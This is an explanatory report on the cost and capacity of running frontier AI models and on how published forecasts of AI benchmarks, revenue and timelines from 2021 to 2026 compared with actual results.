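The best available score on a benchmark is getting more expensive to reach, even though the cost of reaching any fixed score is falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. If the price per token falls to a tenth but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computation, the record costs ten times as much. In an extreme case in December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

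The range is uncertain because only seven models set records on GPQA Diamond and only five on each of the other two benchmarks. The direction is more reliable because record-setting models have moved towards long reasoning, and token prices have not fallen fast enough to offset it.

Part of the rise in accuracy reflects higher spending on each answer. When Gundlach's team held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores among the best-value models improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without raising costs as much.

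This also explains why Zhu found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling. Customers moved to reasoning models that use more tokens, and the extra tokens cancelled out the lower price per token. A customer who had stayed at the same level of performance could have saved a lot of money.

### Whether computing capacity will keep up with demand

Longer inputs greatly reduce how many answers the world's chips can produce. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how fast NVIDIA's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could run the open model Kimi K2.6 while giving each user at least 35 tokens per second. These chips made up about 40% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculated the time needed for arithmetic and for reading memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs.

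| Input for each 1,000 tokens of output | Output tokens per second, all chips | Users served at once, at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 571 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 171 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

An input 16 times as long reduces capacity by a factor of 40. The capacity in the last row is probably an underestimate for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new, and agents can reuse most of their input from a cache.

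Demand is harder to estimate. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year. Software developers alone could need a large share of the world's capacity. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to roughly a million output tokens per person per day, and some Apple engineers can reportedly spend up to $300 a day. If the roughly 14 million developers who use AI daily all used it at rates like these, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

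Epoch expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year and concluded that a shortage was likely soon, especially for long inputs. Its ranges for demand and capacity allow very different dates. If demand grows tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity grows 2.9-fold a year. Demand would take more than four years to catch up if it starts at 200 million tokens per second and capacity at 20 billion, but less than five months if they start at 4 billion and 6 billion. With the longest inputs, demand of 4 billion would already be eight times capacity.

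Capacity has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI's November figure of 4.6-fold annual growth in capacity for agents comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing power, according to its *Our latest work*. Growth of 4.6-fold is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

Some demand is growing even faster. Epoch AI found in October that the value of the work OpenAI's researchers get from coding agents had recently doubled about every month, though researchers at an AI company are unusually heavy users. That month, Epoch AI also published an article on whether there would be enough work for hundreds of millions of agents, more than there are workers in the United States. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents if they run on cheap models.

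A shortage would affect the best models most. Epoch AI expects tokens from these models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models, which are improving quickly enough to match today's best. By May, Anthropic was lowering usage limits at peak hours and offering incentives to use its models at other times.

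## Forecasts made from 2021 to 2023 and what happened

Prices and test scores show how fast language models improved. Whether that pace should have surprised anyone depends on what people had predicted and how confident they were. From 2021, a year after GPT-3, forecasters published predictions precise enough to check.

### Measuring surprise

A single predicted number leaves out the forecaster's confidence. Careful forecasters therefore give a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over all possible results. The real result then falls at some percentile of it:

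percentile = 100 × probability the forecaster gave to this result or a lower one

Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 60% and describes the uncertainty with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 9 points. The middle 90% of the curve runs from about 45% to 75%. An actual score of 70% would fall at the 87th percentile, and a score of 80% at the 99th.

Both scores are above the forecaster's median, but only the second is strong evidence of a bad forecast. Even with perfect forecasts, half of all results would land above the median, but only one in ten should fall outside the 90% range. On 20 unrelated questions, two such misses are normal, while the chance of five or more is about 4%. Such a miss also does more harm, because people who rely on the forecast prepare for scores between 45% and 75%, not 80%.

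A forecaster could avoid all misses by giving very wide ranges. Contests discourage this by basing payment on how much probability the forecaster placed near the actual result. For example, suppose two forecasters both give a median of 60%, but the second has a standard deviation of 20 points and the first has a smaller one. The second has placed about three times as much probability as the first near a score of 80%, but only half as much near 62%.

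### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each question had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters predicted the best score any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years.

Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH is a set of competition problems without multiple-choice answers, and MMLU is the collection of exam questions. The third benchmark is the video test Something-Something V2. The fourth tests robustness with small photographs that a program has altered very slightly, in the way most likely to make a model misclassify them. The table gives the first year's results.

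| Benchmark | Predicted for June 2022 | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something-Something V2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. They had considered any score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to an article by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper for Planned Obsolescence. The MMLU result, from DeepMind's Chinchilla, was also well outside their range, according to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. The other two results were within their range. Robustness improved more slowly than they predicted.

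Steinhardt was no better at predicting progress on MATH. He had found the forecasters' predictions surprisingly high, and he had the impression that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. MATH's creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and they thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. In a talk the following year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022), Steinhardt described progress on the benchmark as much faster than predicted.

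The size of the forecasting error on MATH was partly due to luck. Google published the result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If it had published a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic. How early the score arrived is a better measure of their error. They had predicted 52% for June 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early.

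Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have pushed the MMLU result outside some people's ranges. This limit does not explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to separately predict the 2026 MATH score using software without such a limit. Minerva's 2022 score fell at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

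### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, along with his reasons. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he considered likely.

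Two good forecasts are weak evidence of skill. If a forecaster's 90% ranges contained the actual result only 60% of the time, two results would still both fall inside them 36% of the time. The reasons Steinhardt gave in advance are therefore a useful second check. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. By his count the gain was 18 points, of which he attributes 8 to training the model on worked solutions and 5 to its larger size. He had named most of the causes but forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data.

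The question's rules also made his forecast look more accurate. The paper that set the MATH record also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but the rules excluded the training data it used. If that score had counted, his forecast would have looked too cautious. In the comments on his article, readers disagreed about whether a later score of 84.3% should count, because the model had used a calculator and other code. A forecast of the best score on MATH therefore needs precise rules about which tools and training data are allowed.

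Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better than Steinhardt, and those on Hypermind did worst. In July 2022 the Hypermind forecasters' median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give 74.2%. Their forecasts closed a month after his, so they could have read his reasoning, and they had just seen the score on the same benchmark exceed their range. The real score was again far outside their range. On MATH, however, their distribution was narrower than his and contained the result.

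OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the Hypermind forecasts closed, and announced it seven months later. One participant commented that he had not forecast on the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public. Part of the surprise about MMLU therefore came from secrecy, since forecasters were predicting the performance of a model that was already at or near the end of its training.

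Metaculus forecasters also did well beyond these two questions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pooled the questions from Metaculus' AI tournaments and checked where the results fell in the predicted distributions. It reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a cluster of results at high percentiles would have suggested that forecasters generally expected too little progress. It found no evidence of bias in either direction. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts two years ahead did worse than those less than a year ahead. The large underestimates of progress on MATH and MMLU are therefore not typical of all AI forecasts.

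### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to predict risks to humanity and the trends behind them. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts across many subjects, and others were experts in fields such as AI, climate change and pandemics. Participants could read each other's arguments and revise their forecasts until October.

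By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, including four about AI benchmarks or mathematics. One of the four used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, more than twice what GPT-3's context window could hold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group placed on the outcomes that occurred.

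| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this a chance of about one in 12, and the superforecasters one in 43. In mid-2023, the median forecast on Metaculus was still 2028. All the systems failed the hardest problem in 2025, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of that year's forecasts, reports that several had perfect scores a year later.

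The outcomes in the other three rows were less surprising. A 9.3% chance of a score as high as the real one would put the MATH result at about the 91st percentile of the forecast, inside a 90% range but near its edge. The four outcomes also share a cause, the general improvement of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters were too cautious, but these numbers alone are not enough to measure by how much.

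The superforecasters' first-round forecasts are stronger evidence of a mistake. They put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%, only about 5 points above the score Minerva reached during that round. Steinhardt concluded that many superforecasters had missed Minerva's result and that the experts had probably heard of it in time. The superforecasters raised their estimates in the second round, when at least one participant cited the failure of the 2021 contest as a warning.

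Cotra and Piper report that both groups also expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Developers were already spending more than $100 million on training by 2023.

The experts gave the four AI outcomes 2.5 times as much probability on average as the superforecasters did. This may be because experts expect technology in their own field to advance quickly, which happened to be right for AI, rather than because expertise made them better forecasters. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, where their optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much.

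Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose accuracy matched the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than continuing the trend.

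This result does not show that trend extrapolation would have predicted the AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute also counted questions about climate, weapons and other topics, and many of these concerned unlikely events or slowly changing quantities, which simple methods predict well. For MATH in 2022, assuming no change would have been even less accurate than the forecasts people made.

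### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project on the long-term effects of AI, first surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016 about when AI would reach various milestones. Their predictions were fairly well calibrated overall, but AI progressed more slowly than they predicted in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming.

The second survey took place in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The essay milestone is a matter of judgement, unlike a benchmark score, but an error of years is large for something that was only months away.

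The survey also asked about much more distant milestones. AI Impacts repeated these questions with 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The table gives the year by which their combined estimate reaches a probability of 50%.

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Machines can fully take over every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

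It is too early to check these dates, but the revision suggests that researchers were surprised. The first date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved by 13 years in just over a year. If researchers had expected something like ChatGPT, its release would have changed their estimates much less.

The dates deserve little weight because the researchers' answers evidently depended on the wording of the question at least as much as on any view of how AI would develop. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should soon be able to take over every occupation. Yet in 2023 the researchers put 69 years between these two milestones, and in 2022 they put more than a century between them.

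### Speed, input types and context length

Forecasts of speed, input types and context length are rarer than forecasts of accuracy. Steinhardt discussed all three in mid-2023 in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, but he gave a number only for speed.

He took the speed of human thought as his unit. Drawing on research into inner speech, he put it at 380 words a minute, or roughly 500 tokens. His median forecast was that models in 2030 would write five times as fast, and he gave a 50% chance to the range between half and 20 times human speed. In tokens per second:

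- human thought: 500 ÷ 60 ≈ 8
- median for 2030: 5 × 500 ÷ 60 ≈ 42
- middle half of the distribution: 4 to 167

GPT-6 Astra wrote 54 tokens per second in September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 wrote 103 in November. Leading models are already faster than Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030, but still within the middle half of his range. If speeds do not fall over the next three years, the 2030 result will be somewhat above his median. Steinhardt said he was still very uncertain after more than ten hours with the data, and he was right to give a wide range, because larger models slow output while better hardware speeds it up.

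Steinhardt's essay also includes measurements of GPT-4's speed made in 2023. His team timed it at about 8 tokens per second in April, and another researcher's tracking data showed 12 a couple of months later. The founders of Artificial Analysis later recalled about 40 for that year. Measurements from the time are more reliable than memory, although OpenAI may well have made GPT-4 faster by the end of 2023. GPT-6 Astra is between four and seven times as fast as GPT-4 was in the April and mid-year measurements, compared with a third faster than the speed the founders recalled.

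The essay also predicted how much extra speed would cost. By spreading a model over more chips, a provider could run it k² times as fast in exchange for k times less total output, so five times the cost would give 25 times the speed. Xiaomi's fast service roughly matched this prediction, with ten times the speed at three times the price, but mostly by other means. Anthropic's fast mode offers 2.5 times the speed at twice the price, well short of the predicted four times.

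Steinhardt expected developers to train models on more than text and images, using data such as molecular structures, network traffic, astronomical images and brain scans. He argued that companies would want models that could explain such data, and that they would need new material as they ran out of text. He gave no probabilities and no date before 2030. None of these data types is yet on Google's or Anthropic's lists of accepted inputs. This part of the forecast looks too fast so far, although developers may still train models on such data without accepting it as input.

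Steinhardt noted only that context windows had passed 100,000 tokens and were growing. None of the contests described above had a question about context length either. The closest question used QuALITY, which measures how well a model understands a text of a few thousand tokens, not how much text it can take in. These forecasts therefore don't show whether million-token windows in 2024 came sooner than people expected, or whether the lack of growth since then would have disappointed them.

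Steinhardt also made a "very rough" guess that by 2030 models would do several days of human-equivalent work before they needed outside correction. In 2023, they could write a few thousand tokens of reasoning before they got stuck. Leading models already have a 50% time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, meaning they succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. That is not reliable enough to count as several days of dependable work, but the guess for 2030 no longer looks bold.

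### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story that runs year by year from 2022. He wrote what seemed most likely for the first year, assumed it had happened and went on to the next. He attached no probabilities to individual events, so readers can only judge whether each claim came true and when.

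Models that accept images and video mostly arrived later than in Kokotajlo's story. In the story, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models in 2022 that are about the size of GPT-3 and trained on images, video and perhaps sound. DeepMind's Flamingo fits this description fairly well. The other three companies announced theirs in 2023 and 2024. However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 in 2022, so the story was more accurate about OpenAI than the announcement date suggests.

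Written reasoning worked a few months sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. He expected models in 2024 to write notes to themselves but easily get distracted and end up producing gibberish. By 2025, he expected developers to have lost interest in making models bigger and to want them to run for longer before answering. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, so he had the right idea three years in advance.

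Kokotajlo was wrong about video games, which were central to his story. In it, developers train models on games, and by 2026 people play alongside AI companions. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that it had not occurred to him how many tokens the images would take. At current figures of two images per second and 250 tokens per image, an hour of play comes to 1.8 million tokens, which would cost about $14 at Fable 5.2's price for new input. Many games need far more than two images per second.

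Kokotajlo also wrongly predicted that new factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024. He underestimated how many people would use chatbots regularly. He expected hundreds of millions by 2026, but told Collier that the real number was already in the billions.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" so far* (2025) split the first three years of the story into 35 claims. Its author graded 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share graded fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grading took about an hour and relied largely on intuition, and some claims were as vague as "the hype is building". A stricter grader could easily reach a different total, but one would expect accuracy to fall as forecasts reach further ahead.

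The technical claims in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario were more accurate than the social ones. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate political territories, each with its own software, and now says he basically got this wrong. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that technical progress is easier to predict because it often follows a steady trend, while politics and culture do not. However, this is only one scenario, and people return to it partly because so much of it came true, so forgotten scenarios from 2021 would probably score lower.

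## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 against results

People who made forecasts in late 2024 could learn from the failures of the 2021 contest and had already seen the first reasoning models. Their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were much closer to the results than the 2021 forecasts had been. Their forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate, and many forecasts for 2026 were again too low.

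### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of the 421 participants, most of whom found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 2047 for the same milestone. Three-quarters of the AI Digest group saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

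Survey respondents forecast what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second includes o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

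| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |

The largest error was 20 points, compared with 38 points for MATH in the 2021 contest. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts were too high.

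The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect in large part because many people answered late. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the o3 announcement. They had to predict a rise of 16 or 17 points, while those who answered earlier had to predict one of nearly 39. Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered before the announcement, came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 early forecasters.

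On Cybench, some forecasters did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring more scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of 39 tasks, though the full test has 40.

Epoch AI found the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified slightly puzzling. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, so it doubted that they had held scores down. But OpenAI later found faulty tests in at least 16% of the tasks, so a score of 88% would have required some luck or memorised fixes.

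The results are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised this to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error on that benchmark. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems. These uncertainties are too small to explain the forecasters' error on Cybench, but they make it hard to judge how accurate the other four forecasts were.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. Those results are therefore little help in judging which group is right about 2030, although the AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would naively suggest that 2030 is on track.

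### Revenue, risk and public concern

The same forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (December's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated starting figure explains part of the error. The survey's total of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, whereas Epoch AI puts the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have turned $6.4 billion into about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the error, and the rest arose because revenue grew faster than forecast, by 4.8-fold.

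Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected the share to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, or 20 people in a poll of 1,000. It rose to 0.625%, or about six people.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for the same rise in model autonomy. OpenAI made both changes. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which forecasters had given only a 30% chance. Many had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with little training.

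The survey had no questions about context windows, output speed or new types of input. OSWorld, with its screenshots, came closest.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, started a panel that answers new questions about AI every month. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing a year of a US government forecasting tournament in the top 2%, and the others by doing very well on a public forecasting website.

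These experts were more senior than AI Digest's readers and expected slower progress. In 2025, only 23% of them predicted that FrontierMath would be saturated by the end of 2030, compared with 6% of the public. OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026, more than four years before that deadline. Benjamin Todd, a writer who was also on the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that the best FrontierMath score that month was 94%, up from 40% at the end of 2025, partly because Epoch AI corrected faulty problems.

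The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave it at least an 81% chance by 2040, and the least optimistic quarter gave it no more than 30%.

In September 2026, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. This is more than substantial help, so the event the experts were asked about has happened. If the official result depended on a decision by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, the question would not be settled before 2028, because the institute waits at least two years after a solution is published.

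One event that was given a 20% chance does not prove the forecast was too low, but its early date is stronger evidence. The solution came about a year after the forecast, and 20% spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030 is only about 4% a year.

A forecast can depend heavily on a small test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

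A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the previous leaders had solved one each. Five out of 15 is consistent with a true success rate between about 12% and 62%. Todd reports a best score of 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight out of 15. The experts were too cautious, but the question counts the highest score on any set of problems, so one lucky run can determine the outcome.

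### The panel's time horizon forecast

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

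On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's forecast for December and just below the other two forecasts.

The experts had in effect predicted a slowdown. Rising from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days means doubling every seven months or so. METR's estimate in January was a doubling every 131 days since 2023, and that rate would have given:

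1.5 × 2^(255 ÷ 131) ≈ 5.8 hours

This estimate assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, for which METR calculated the 131 days.

Later models have probably passed the forecasts by a wide margin. Naam and Faisal discuss 80% horizons, extrapolated from benchmarks, of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's model and six for Google's, though such extrapolations are less reliable than direct measurements. The official record for December will depend on which models METR has tested by then, because it measures some models late and skips others.

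Panelists also predicted when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the nine-hour estimate is right, the horizon has already passed eight hours.

On both questions, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 tournament. In the panel's first three surveys, the superforecasters had predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of comparisons and more in 4%, with no clear difference in the rest. They also changed their minds more: on a ten-point scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06.

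### A disputed question about scenarios

In its first survey, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, say each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, the experts predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

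The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. Another sees a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and expects nobody to choose it otherwise. Both could answer 23%, but only the second believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress.

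One of the study's authors defended the format, which uses the panel's later judgement to settle a question that has no objective answer. But by early December 2025, the institute had changed the wording of its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The critics also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the bottom of the scale. In it, AI can do about half the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The author replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes, and agreed that the results should include this qualification.

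The critics were right about the probability, and the 23% figure is little use for judging the panel's accuracy. The dispute does not affect the panel's forecasts of benchmark scores and time horizons, which anyone can check against results.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and far surpasses people during 2027. The scenario contains many dated numbers, so its creators could later calculate how fast real progress was compared with what it described. A pace of 65% means that one year of real progress covers about eight months of the scenario.

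In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of what AI 2027 had predicted. The table gives some of the predictions behind that figure.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
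| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading US company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario assumed, mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. Their descriptions of AI agents were more accurate. They had expected personal assistants that few people used and specialised coding agents that changed how programmers worked.

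Time horizons grew at 66% of the pace shown in the scenario's chart, but that chart contained an error. They grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the model the chart was supposed to represent.

The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. That reason is sensible, but the same data still support grades from 58% to 84%.

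A note they added in July raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of this increase may come from a change in what they counted, because the update leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. The biggest error in the new set was the prediction for public concern about AI, which had not risen at all on the measure they had chosen. The scenario also has the Chinese government merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened.

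Naam's criticism is much harsher. In his comparison, *AI 2027* implies 80% time horizons 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times as long as those in Google's. But most of each gap is the difference between benchmarks and everyday research, which is 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google and would exist even if the scenario had predicted the benchmarks perfectly. The scenario is ahead of the benchmarks by a factor of about three. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would need almost six months to catch up. Eighteen months after publication, that lag means progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace, in line with the creators' own grade.

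Progress was slower than *AI 2027* predicted, but that does not contradict everything its writers believed. The scenario shows the course of events they considered most likely, and their median dates were later. Lifland, for example, expected AI to outperform the best human programmers in 2030. The writers also graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of predictions and results that others can check.

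### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, overestimated 2025 results on nearly all the benchmarks except FrontierMath, which she predicted a week before the o3 announcement. She also forecast revenue of about $17 billion. In mid-January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

| Measure | January 2026 | Cotra's median for December | 20th to 80th percentile | Latest result |
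|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours | about a working week |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | not given | 166 in September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60 to $300 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

By early March, Cotra thought her time horizon forecast was clearly too low. If the latest models have reached about 40 hours, the result is near her 80th percentile, which is a moderate error.

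Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index looks accurate. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. At the 15.5 points a year that Cotra cited, the record would rise another four or five points by the end of December. Her accuracy therefore differs between two measures of the same models. Part of the reason may be that METR changed its tasks during the year. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November update that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

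Cotra also named ten tasks. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of 2026, and five harder ones about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Field | Task with a chance of about 80% | Mid-August | Task with a chance of about 20% | Mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | finish *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | not done |
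| Organising | a child's birthday party | unclear | a wedding with 100 guests | not done |
| Video | a coherent four-minute story | close | a short film of festival quality | not done |
| Making games | a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | a very good game, ten hours long if text-based | not done |
| Mathematics | the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | done | a paper fit for a top journal | unclear |

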